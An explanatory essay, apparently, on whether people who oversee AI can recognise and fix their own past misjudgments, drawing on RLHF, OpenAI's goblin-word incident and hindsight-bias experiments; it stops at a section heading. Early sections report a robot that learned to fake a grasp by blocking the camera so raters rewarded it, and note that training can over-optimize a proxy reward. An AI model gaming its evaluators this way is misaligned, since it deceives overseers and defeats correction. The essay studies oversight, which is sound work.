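# Whether human overseers can notice and correct their own past misjudgments of AI

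## Why oversight by feedback depends on noticing past errors

People oversee AI systems mostly through repeated judgments. Someone looks at what a system does and decides whether it is good enough, developers change the system accordingly, and then someone looks again. An overseer is any person or team whose judgment affects how developers train, release or use an AI system, including paid raters, users who press a feedback button, outside testers and the executives who approve a launch. The appeal of this process, called iterative oversight, is that no single judgment has to be right, since a later round can undo an earlier mistake. But that works only if somebody discovers the mistake.

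In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers tried to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which the robot came closer to the goal. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), retelling the case, attributes the mistake to raters seeing the scene from a single angle. Whenever they picked a false grasp, training treated the pick as correct, and the robot got better at the pose. The researchers later added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth.

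### Where human judgments enter

The robot experiment used an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a higher numerical score, called a reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Asking them about every attempt would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences and use its predictions as the rewards (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

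*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the technical paper behind the robot experiment, describes three processes that run at the same time. The system acts and adjusts itself to earn more predicted reward. Software selects pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and sends them to a person to compare. The reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons people have made so far. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

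The fitting step turns scores into probabilities. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, then

$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

When the totals are equal, the predicted chance of choosing either option is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, whether or not those choices were correct. The paper also assumes a 10% chance that the person answered at random, on the grounds that raters make mistakes at a constant rate even when the difference is obvious. This helps with scattered mistakes but does little about the false grasps, where the camera angle pushed every rater towards the same wrong answer.

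Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. New human judgments can correct the reward model where it predicts people's preferences wrongly, but they can't correct the raters' own mistakes. If raters think a robot hand is grasping an object when it only appears to be, the next comparisons come from the same raters with the same camera view, so they confirm the error.

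Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for training chatbots. Developers train a language model to answer questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally have the language model produce many answers and shift it towards the ones that score well. The last step therefore relies on predicted preferences. Lambert calls the reward a proxy at best and warns that training can over-optimize it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that evaluators of this kind may misrepresent the judgments they learned from. So the final model can inherit a rater's mistake, the reward model's mistake about what the rater meant, or both.

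RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training on text, but people still supply judgments. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crowd workers choose between answers and carry out safety evaluations. Outside testers' findings inform the company's risk assessments and launch decisions.

Those launch decisions belong to a slower loop, in which a company tests a model, releases it, observes what happens and trains the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this iterative deployment and presents learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. At each stage, people have to use their judgment to choose the tests and the passing standard, approve the release, decide which complaints matter, and pick what to change. Unlike a rater's bad pick, which is one among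 hundreds or thousands, a bad launch decision reaches every user. Companies also make few launch decisions, so they get little practice.

### Four conditions for correction

Correcting a past misjudgment requires four things. Someone must have recorded the judgment, or at least remember it reliably. Evidence that bears on it must turn up. Someone must recognise from that evidence that the judgment was wrong. And someone must repair its effects, which by then may include a finished model.

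OpenAI met these conditions slowly and only in part. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not pursue these early findings because the prevalence "did not look especially alarming".

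A few months later, mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and staff investigated more closely. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as other users. Staff could trace the cause because they could go back to outputs from training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This effect was unintended and arose because someone had misjudged how well the reward captured playfulness.

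OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but this came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 was released with the same habit, so OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress it in Codex. The harm was trivial, and words are about the easiest thing to count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers would produce no telltale word to count, and it's much less clear that anyone would have found it.

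Without a record of the reasons for a decision, people can later disagree about whether it was a mistake, as happened with GPT-2. OpenAI at first held back this language model in 2019 over fears of misuse. It later attributed the decision to an outdated view that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, rejected that account in March 2025, saying that "none of it" rested on such a view and that the staged release was consistent with OpenAI's present approach (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI may have learned from a real mistake, but if Brundage is right, it has drawn a lesson from an error it didn't make. A note of the reasons written in 2019 would do more to settle this than either side's recollection.

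### Misjudgments, bad outcomes and who notices

A misjudgment is a judgment that was wrong by the standard it was meant to meet. The raters, for example, were supposed to say which clip came closer to a grasp, and they picked clips with no grasp in them. A sound decision followed by a bad result is not a misjudgment. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a serious failure after release at 5%, and the failure happens. That alone shows very little about whether the estimate was wrong. If the reviewer gave the same 5% to twenty separate releases and five of them failed, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because with a true risk of 5% and independent releases, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 400 such sets. A careless approval that turns out well is still a misjudgment, though hardly anyone will look for it.

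Real cases can be hard to classify as misjudgments. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change doesn't show whether the earlier rating was a misjudgment or a fair reading of the evidence at the time. OpenAI's dismissal of the goblins in November is also hard to classify, because it was right as a judgment about danger but wrong as a judgment about whether something in training was broken, and the company lost months as a result.

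It also matters who finds the error. In OpenAI's account of the robot, the researchers deal with the false grasps, and nothing suggests that the raters realised what they had been choosing. With the goblins, users and employees reported the problem. The AI system gets fixed even when someone other than the original overseer finds the error, but this requires someone with a better view than the overseer had. It can also leave the overseer as error-prone as before, because someone who never learns of a mistake will probably make it again in the next round.

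### A simple model of accumulating errors

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on recognition. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $e(t)$ be the share of judgments in force at round $t$ that are wrong. In each round, evidence exposes a share $o$ of these errors, overseers recognise a share $r$ of the exposed ones, and they repair a share $c$ of those they recognise. New errors arrive at a rate $n$. Then

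$$e(t+1) = (1 - o\,r\,c)\,e(t) + n$$

The error rate stops moving once repairs keep pace with new mistakes, that is, when $o\,r\,c\,e = n$. It therefore settles at $n/(o\,r\,c)$. Take $n$ = 2%, $o$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.8, and start with no errors at all:

| Round | Error rate if overseers recognise half of exposed errors ($r$ = 0.5) | Error rate if they recognise a tenth ($r$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
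| 10 | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 43.5% |
| Long run | 10% | 50% |

The overseers in the two columns are equally careful when they first judge, and they see the same evidence. By the end, one group is wrong 10% of the time and the other 50%. After three rounds, though, their error rates differ by less than a percentage point, so a team could easily mistake a weak correction loop for a good one early on. Because the three shares multiply, effort helps most when it goes toward the smallest one. With $r$ at 0.1, perfect repair ($c$ = 1) would only lower the long-run error rate from 50% to 40%, while doubling $r$ to 0.2 would lower it to 25%.

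The model is probably too optimistic in at least two ways. It keeps $n$ fixed, but a system that has learned from bad judgments may produce work that is harder to judge, as the robot did. It also treats all errors as equally easy to recognise, but those that survive several rounds are presumably the hardest for people to see. The model has no separate term for the record of a judgment, which affects $r$ by giving people something to compare the evidence with, and $c$ by showing what else depended on the judgment.

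Without a record, $r$ depends on memory, which hindsight bias and memory reconstruction can distort. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was, or to recall their earlier estimate as closer to it than it was. Memory reconstruction is when people fill gaps in a memory with present knowledge and with beliefs about what they would have done. An overseer subject to either may remember a better judgment than the one they made, and so fail to recognise their error.

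Pre-registration and audit logs are meant to prevent this. Pre-registration means recording a prediction, or a plan for judging a result, in a fixed and dated form before anyone knows the result. An audit log is a dated record of what a system did or what an overseer decided, kept so that someone can check it later. Christiano and colleagues stored their raters' comparisons in a database that comes close to an audit log, though a limited one. It holds the two clips and the rater's preference between them, but leaves out any pair the rater could not compare. Someone could use it to show an old pair to a second rater, but it does not record what the first rater thought the robot was doing.

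## Recalling a prediction after learning the outcome

An overseer who kept no record of an old judgment has to remember it, usually after learning the outcome. Psychologists have studied this situation since the early 1970s, using predictions about politics, medical cases and trivia. In the most directly relevant experiments, researchers keep each person's original answer and compare it with what the person later remembers.

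### Predictions about Nixon's trips

In the founding experiment, reported in *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students about US President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972. The students rated how likely each of fifteen possible outcomes was for each trip, from 0 to 100%. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once and agreeing to a joint space programme with the Soviet Union. Two weeks later for some students, and three to six months later for others, the researchers handed out the same lists in a different order and asked the students to recall their original ratings.

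Nobody had warned the students about this second task. Those who couldn't remember a number were asked to give the one they would have given before the trip, so the answers mix memory with guesswork. Students then marked which events they believed had happened.

If forgetting only added noise, about as many students would mostly overstate their earlier probabilities as understate them. For events they believed had happened, 74 of the 100 students who erred mostly in one direction remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 58 of 102 mostly remembered giving lower ones, a majority that could easily be due to chance. If people who oversee AI are similar, someone who called a failure unlikely before it happened will tend to remember giving it a higher probability, while someone who predicted a failure that never happened may remember that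 prediction fairly well.

The bias also seemed more common when more time passed between prediction and recall. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students showed the bias after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Those percentages count people and don't show how far their recollections shifted. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical recollection at each level of original estimate. According to those lines, students who had said 40% remembered saying about 69% if they thought the event had happened and about 32% if they thought it had not. These figures are rough because some of the points used to fit the lines come from five or fewer answers.

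The result that matters most for correcting errors is that students misremembered their predictions in a way that hid most of their surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally rated impossible had happened, and 16% of those they had put at 5%. But according to the probabilities they remembered giving, almost nothing they had thought unlikely had come true. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a person who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen and remembers having said 50%. This person may resolve to be readier for events that look 50% likely, and so will be unprepared for the next 30% event. Someone who remembered the real number might have concluded that the evidence was poor and that more surprises were coming. Fischhoff and Beyth present this effect on learning as a reasonable speculation, since the experiment didn't test whether students' later predictions suffered.

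Some students attended only the second session, so they had made no predictions and had to estimate what they would have predicted. For events they believed had happened, about 69% of them leaned towards the outcome, close to the 74% among students who had made real predictions. Those students had written their predictions down, but the researchers kept the questionnaires. Committing to a number therefore seems to give little protection against leaning towards the outcome.

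### A war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments in which people had no earlier prediction to remember. They read passages of about 150 words on little-known events, including a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and the cases of two patients in therapy. Some readers saw only the passage. Others also saw a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, though for most of these readers it was false.

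English-speaking readers who saw no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Readers who learned that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and announcing an outcome raised its estimated probability in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

That increase may be reasonable. If the Gurkhas had won two of four earlier wars just like this one, another win would be a good reason to put their chances above 50%. The other two experiments therefore asked people to set the outcome aside. One group had to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another group had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

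Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who thought the British had won rated this sentence's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. People whom Fischhoff told of a British victory and asked to ignore it believed they would have seen the sentence's importance anyway. Similarly, when an overseer rereads an old test report after an incident, the line that hinted at the problem stands out, and it's easy to believe that it stood out before. A stored copy of the evidence therefore can't show how someone interpreted it at the time unless they also recorded their judgment.

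Researchers call the Nixon study's format the memory design and the Gurkha study's format the hypothetical design. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with the number of keys on a piano. In the memory design, a person guesses 50, learns that the answer is 88, and later recalls having guessed 80. In the hypothetical design, the person learns the answer first and then claims they would have guessed 80.

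Only the memory design tests whether people can recall their own judgments. The hypothetical design has no earlier judgment to recall, so researchers have to compare one group with another. The memory design also avoids the argument about what is reasonable to believe after the event. If someone guessed 50, a memory of 80 is wrong, however sensible 80 might be as an estimate now. The hypothetical design is closer to what happens when someone reviews a colleague's decision, or one of their own that they never put into words or numbers.

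### Measuring the shift

A simple measure gives the shift $s$ as a share of the distance between the original answer and the truth:

$$s = \frac{\text{recalled} - \text{original}}{\text{truth} - \text{original}}$$

If someone estimated 40, learned that the truth was 80 and then recalled estimating 50, their memory moved 10 of the 40 points toward the truth, so $s$ is 25%. It is 0% if they recall their estimate perfectly and 100% if they recall having been exactly right. A negative value means that the memory moved away from the truth. In the piano example, $s$ is 30/38, or 79%. For predictions about whether something will happen, the truth is 100% if it happened and 0% if it didn't.

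The measure doesn't work when the original answer was exactly right, and it becomes erratic when the answer was nearly right. It also can't separate bias from ordinary forgetting in a single case, because a random error in recall will often be closer to the truth than the original answer was. Researchers therefore include control questions whose answers people never learn. Bernstein and colleagues describe the classic finding that people recall their answers to control questions more accurately, and that their errors on these questions go in both directions.

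Rearranging the formula shows that the shift makes the remembered error $(1 - s)$ times the real one. With $s$ at 25%, a forecaster who scores past predictions by squared error, as is common, will think that their squared error was 44% lower than it was.

### Why recollections move towards the outcome

Hindsight bias in memory has two sources. Learning the outcome can make the original prediction harder to retrieve, and people who can't retrieve it rebuild it with the outcome in mind. Most researchers treat the rebuilding as the main cause. A reviewer who put the risk of a failure at 20% and has forgotten the number might start from the fact that the failure happened and adjust downwards too little. Or they might think through the case again and find that the reasons for expecting a failure come to mind first.

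The bias seems to depend on how strong the memory of the outcome is relative to the memory of the original prediction. Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which hearing the correct answer three times produced more bias than hearing it once, and another in which people showed less bias a week after learning the answer than immediately afterwards, presumably because their memory of the answer had begun to fade. A serious AI incident is likely to produce strong and lasting bias, since a team will go over what happened many times and nobody will forget it.

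Some psychologists argue that errors in reconstructing an old estimate are a side effect of sensible learning. In their view, people who learn a fact revise what they know about the whole subject, and later use that revised knowledge to reconstruct the estimate. Gross, Kreis and colleagues tested this idea with the populations of countries in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation* (2023). In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (2025), Kreis, Hermann and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with 300 participants and a more familiar subject, the sugar content of food.

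In an experiment from Kreis's (2025) dissertation, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, participants estimated the grams of sugar in 32 foods, such as a kiwi weighing 85 grams. One group then learned the true values for those foods, and a second group learned the values for 32 other foods. A third group saw the same numbers as the first group, but labelled as the longitudes of European cities, and a control group read an unrelated text. Everyone then tried to recall their original estimates before estimating the sugar in a new set of foods.

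In both groups that had learned about sugar, people's recollections of their earlier estimates moved towards the true values, and their estimates for the new foods improved. Neither change appeared in the group that saw longitudes or in the control group. This counts against the idea that people's recollections simply move towards the last number they saw. It also means that learning about similar cases can change a person's memory of a judgment before they find out whether that judgment was right. A rater who learns that a certain kind of confident answer is often false may come to remember having doubted such answers all along.

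The same experiment shows how much people forget even without interference. The session took about 18 minutes, yet the control group reproduced only 40% of their estimates exactly. The figure was 35% for people who had learned the values for the same foods and 33% for those who had learned about other foods. New knowledge made exact recall rarer, but the bigger problem was that all three groups had to rebuild most of their answers.

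But updated knowledge can't be the whole explanation. If people simply made the estimate again with what they now knew, their recollections would be as close to the truth as their estimates for new foods. Kreis reports that the recollections were further away in both studies. People may also consider how accurate they were likely to have been, and avoid giving an answer that seems too close to the truth.

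If the bias is a by-product of learning, it may do no harm. Fischhoff and Beyth considered the possibility, in a footnote, that people need only sound present estimates, not accurate memories of their old ones. This is reasonable for future judgments, because a rater who has learned from feedback will make fewer new mistakes, which means a lower $n$ in the earlier model of accumulating errors. But the old ratings are still in the training data, and a rater who remembers them as better than they were has no reason to correct them. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, noted that surprisingly little research had directly examined how the bias relates to learning from experience.

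### How large and how reliable the bias is

Two meta-analyses found a small to moderate average effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and the answers people gave. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found a mean effect of .39 (95% confidence interval .36 to .42), measured as a difference between averages in standard deviations. The correlation of .17 converts to about .35 standard deviations, so the two results agree well.

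Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close copy of the experiment in which people answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and found an average effect of 0.60 among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons.

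FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The failed replications, one by Seda and colleagues and one by Pinto in 2024, both looked at depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words, so the atlas may be counting one set of data twice.

The last column of the table gives each effect as the chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. With no bias, that chance would be 50%. The conversion assumes bell-shaped distributions and is only approximate for the meta-analyses.

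| Source | Design | Effect (standard deviations) | Chance of the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Various, 122 studies | about 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | Various, 95 studies | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hypothetical, 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | Hypothetical, 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |

Both replications used the hypothetical design, so neither directly tests whether people misremember their own predictions. The meta-analyses pool different kinds of study, so their overall averages don't isolate memory either. The best evidence here for false recall comes from the Nixon study and the experiments on populations and sugar. That evidence is decent, but two of the three sources come from overlapping teams and concern numerical facts, where the bias tends to be strongest. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects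 for almanac questions (general-knowledge questions, often with numerical answers) than for real events or case histories.

Some remembered answers can shift a good deal even when the average shift is small. When people recall a third of their answers exactly, for example, those answers add nothing to the average. Still, a small average shift means that most decisions would probably come out the same. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar they were with the task and what they learned about the outcome.

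The direction of the error matters as much as its size, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out across many remembered judgments. The reviewer who gave twenty releases a 5% chance of failure each saw five fail. Under those estimates, the chance of five or more failures was about one in 400. If the reviewer's memory moves each estimate 25% of the way toward the outcome, the reviewer remembers saying 29% for the releases that failed and 4% for the others. Under the remembered estimates, the chance of five or more failures is about one in 32. The reviewer might still notice that something was wrong, but the evidence would look far weaker than it was.

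### Experts and surprising outcomes

Expertise does not clearly protect people from hindsight bias. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on the subject, lists studies that found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in fields such as medical diagnosis and business start-ups. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affects the size of the bias. But in the sugar experiment, the overall pattern was the same even though participants knew the subject better than they know the populations of countries.

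Evidence is mixed on whether a very surprising outcome protects people from hindsight bias by making it hard to claim they expected it. In Fischhoff's experiments, being told an outcome multiplied the odds people gave it by a larger factor when the outcome looked less likely to people who hadn't been told. But Bernstein and colleagues describe a study by Yopchick and Kim in which surprise reversed the bias. Participants read about a fictional battle in which one side had better discipline. Those who then learned that this side had lost underestimated how likely an uninformed person would be to predict the result.

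How predictable an outcome looks in hindsight seems to depend on whether people can explain it. An outcome that fits the known facts comes to look obvious, while one that the facts pointed firmly against can look less foreseeable than it was. Overseers are therefore most likely to think they saw an AI failure coming when they can easily explain it afterwards.

People can also come to see a bad result as less predictable when they were responsible for it, because this protects them from the thought that their own decision caused it. Bernstein and colleagues call this defensive processing. An executive who approved a failed launch could then remember the risk as lower than it had seemed at the time, while an engineer who had no say in the launch could remember it as higher. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought that hindsight bias was probably caused mainly by ordinary thinking rather than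 self-protection, but participants in experiments seldom have a product or a reputation at stake.

### Warnings and imagined alternatives

Telling people about hindsight bias and asking them to avoid it doesn't work. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". Guilbault and colleagues had already found that studies which tried to reduce the bias, by whatever method, showed effects no smaller than other studies did. This makes sense if people are rebuilding a forgotten answer, because people who are warned know that the result is probably off but not by how much. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the bias does disappear when the experimenter discredits the answer that people have just learned. This helps explain how the bias works, but an overseer can't use it when the outcome is real.

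Asking people to explain how things could have gone differently has worked better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them which of three diagnoses was correct. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might have been right. The task reminds people of evidence they overlooked once they knew the answer. The neuropsychologists were again judging what they would have said, so the study doesn't show that listing reasons helps anyone recall an estimate they actually gave.

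Blank and colleagues write that such methods have sometimes succeeded, but that it usually takes great effort to reduce the bias by much. They add that how hard it is to think of reasons can affect people's judgments separately from the reasons themselves. A reviewer who struggles to imagine how a failed launch might have gone well could become more convinced that it was bound to fail. Fischhoff suggested in 2025 that it "might help" to assist people in reconstructing how things looked to them at the time.

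## Remembering one's own choices a few minutes later

Most people in the experiments on hindsight bias had to recall a number, but raters and reviewers more often have to recall a choice, such as which of two answers they preferred or whether they let a model pass. Psychologists have rarely studied this kind of memory. Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar (2026), in *Remembering what you did*, point to a meta-analysis of 617 studies of memory for events, none of which measured whether people could remember what they had done or decided. Tests of memory for choices are hard to interpret, because someone who repeats an earlier choice may remember it, or may have forgotten it and chosen the same way again.

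In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with games in which people's choices improved as they played. Someone who forgot an early choice and tried to recover it by choosing again would therefore tend to misremember it in a recognisable way. The researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 500 people in total.

### Wrong guesses in a grid

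In the first game, 300 people looked for black squares hidden in a six-by-six grid and lost a point for every white square they touched. After four rounds, the researchers brought back the first grid with the black squares revealed. They offered $2 to anyone who repeated their original guesses in order, mistakes included, and $1 to anyone who came close. Participants first had to pass a check that they understood they should copy their earlier play rather than try to score well.

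Participants touched an average of 13.8 white squares in the first round and 8.6 in the repeat, more than a third fewer, although typically only two minutes and 13 seconds had passed. Before replaying the grid, a separate group of 49 people had to state how many wrong guesses they had made. They reported 7.3 on average but had made 12.5, so rushing through the replay doesn't explain the shortfall.

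Sawa and colleagues had predicted that people who learned the grids were symmetrical would remember their first round as if they had already known this, and so would recall fewer mistakes than the others. The first grid was symmetrical for everyone, but only half of the participants played symmetrical grids in the later rounds and so learned the pattern. This helped them touch fewer white squares by the fourth round, 7.8 against 12.0 in the other group. But when the two groups reproduced their first round, they included 8.3 and 8.9 wrong guesses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

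People were partly aware that they remembered their choices too favorably. After the repeat, 60% said they had touched fewer white squares than in the original round. But the 18% who thought they had matched their original number had touched 4.9 fewer on average, and the 23% who thought they had touched more had actually touched about the same number.

Forgetting alone could also explain the whole result. A good round takes fewer clicks than a bad one, so people who forget some of their clicks will seem to remember playing better than they did.

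### Choices between boxes

The second game removed that problem by requiring the same number of choices from everyone, however well they played. On each of 60 turns, 100 people each picked one of three boxes. One box held gems worth a point each, and the other two held worthless stones. A number on each box gave the quantity inside, and after every choice the players saw inside all three. The researchers did not tell them that one position (left, middle or right, depending on the player) never held gems. Players gradually learned to avoid it, though only 22% mentioned a pattern when asked afterwards. They then saw the same 60 sets of boxes again and earned points for repeating their original choices.

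Players repeated 66% of their earlier choices, twice the rate expected from guessing. They did better on choices that had won gems (70%) than on those that had won stones (63%). Part of this gap may come from guessing. The gems were never in the losing position, so a player who has forgotten a choice and avoids that position when guessing will be right more often about the gem choices.

Players also remembered avoiding the losing position earlier than they actually had. In the original game they chose it less and less over time, but in the repeat they chose it at a low and fairly steady rate from the start. The overall rates were almost identical, at 25% and 24%, so players remembered roughly how often they had made this mistake, but their error was mainly about when they had made it.

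For the third experiment, another 100 people played 50 turns. The researchers told them about the losing position before the repeat, and during the repeat the researchers marked in green the box that had held the gems. If players had been knowingly improving their record, the marks would have made that easier. But if the right answer merely felt familiar, and players mistook that feeling for a memory of having chosen it, the marks would have let them discount the feeling. The results fit the second explanation better. Players now reproduced their gradual learning, including their early mistakes, and the trend in the repeat did not differ significantly from the original. The gap between successes and failures remained, at 69% against 62%.

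The improvement is uncertain, because finding a significant distortion in one experiment and not in the next doesn't show that the two differ, and Sawa and colleagues report no direct comparison of the trends. The overall rates don't show an improvement either. Choices of the losing position fell from 28% in the original game to 26% in the repeat, a drop at least as large as in the earlier experiment.

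### What people fill the gaps with

The kinds of mistakes people made in the repeat are more revealing than the number. On some turns, a player had chosen the gems but later recalled choosing another box. Both of the other boxes held stones on that turn, so a wish to look successful gave no reason to prefer either. Random errors would have landed on the losing position half the time, but players picked it only 40% of the time in the second experiment and 38% in the third.

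The numbers on the boxes had a similar effect. In the original game, players favoured boxes with higher numbers, which was sensible because more gems earned more points and extra stones lost them no points. When they later misremembered a choice, they picked the higher-numbered of the two remaining boxes about 65% of the time in both experiments.

Sawa and colleagues conclude that people combine what they remember choosing with what they think they would have chosen and what they would choose now. One possible shortcut is to make the decision again and report the answer. This spares people from storing a copy of how they used to think, and it works well if they mostly need to recall recent decisions and their way of deciding changes slowly. It fails when their way of deciding has changed since the original choice. Players liked high numbers throughout the game, so that preference is a fair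 guide to their early choices, but their avoidance of the losing position is a bad guide because they had not yet learned it at first.

In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported that when he asked people to retell an unfamiliar Native American story, they shortened it and dropped or altered details that made little sense to them. He argued that people mostly rebuild a memory from fragments, using general knowledge of how things tend to go, which he called a schema. Hindsight researchers rely on the same idea when they say that people rebuild a forgotten estimate with the outcome in mind.

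For memories of one's own actions, the relevant knowledge is about oneself. Mazor and colleagues treat the process as a rough form of Bayesian inference, in which a person weighs a faint memory against how likely they were to act that way. Suppose a reviewer is trying to remember whether they passed or failed a particular answer. In odds form, the calculation is

$$\frac{P(\text{passed} \mid \text{memory})}{P(\text{failed} \mid \text{memory})} = \frac{P(\text{memory} \mid \text{passed})}{P(\text{memory} \mid \text{failed})} \times \frac{P(\text{passed})}{P(\text{failed})}$$

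A reviewer whose standard has changed can misjudge what they decided earlier. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has a faint memory that is twice as likely if they passed an answer as if they failed it. At the time, they passed 60% of such answers, so the odds that they passed this one are 2 × 60/40, or three to one, and they should be 75% confident that they did. But if they have since become stricter and would now pass only 10%, and they use that figure instead, the odds become 2 × 10/90. They will then put the chance that they passed it at 18% and conclude that they probably failed it. A vivid memory, 50 times as likely if they passed the answer, would prevent this error, because even with the 10% figure they would be 85% confident that they passed it.

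Mazor and colleagues add that people learn what they are like from what they remember doing. A reviewer who wrongly remembers being strict will therefore come to see themselves as strict, and will use that belief to fill the next gap in their memory.

### Changed attitudes that people do not notice

A 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, described in detail in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), provides striking evidence that people read their present views into the past. Goethals and Reckman asked American high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, with a fourth student who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued the opposite case. Most of the students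 who had supported busing came out against it, and those who had opposed it became much less opposed.

The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and said they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. Students in a comparison group recalled their opinions very accurately. Those who had supported busing and changed their minds remembered having been against it, and remembered being more opposed than the students who really had been opposed. None of the students said the discussion had changed their view, and most said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or given them support for what they already thought.

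Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a milder version of the same effect. They asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and selected those with firm views. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, the students read a one-sided article about the research. On a nine-point scale where 1 is the firmest view, students whose article contradicted them moved from 2.23 to 4.02. They recalled having started at 3.58, about 75% of the way from their old opinion to their new one. In a second experiment, the corresponding figures were 2.18, 3.92 and 3.48, again about 75%.

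Some of that shift is probably ordinary forgetting. Students whose article agreed with them also remembered their views as about 0.4 points milder than they had reported, and people who start near the end of a scale have more room to err in one direction than the other. But the shift was about three times as large among students who had read the opposing article. How well students remembered or understood the article had no clear relation to how accurately they recalled their old view, so careful reading doesn't seem to prevent the error.

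Wolfe and Williams discuss the psychologist Michael Ross's 1989 theory that people recall a past attitude by starting from their present one and asking themselves whether they are likely to have changed. The students in the busing study assumed they hadn't, and so reported their new opinion as their old one. The theory also allows for the opposite mistake. A reviewer who has just been through training and expects it to have made a difference might remember their old ratings as worse than they were.

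### Test answers recalled months later

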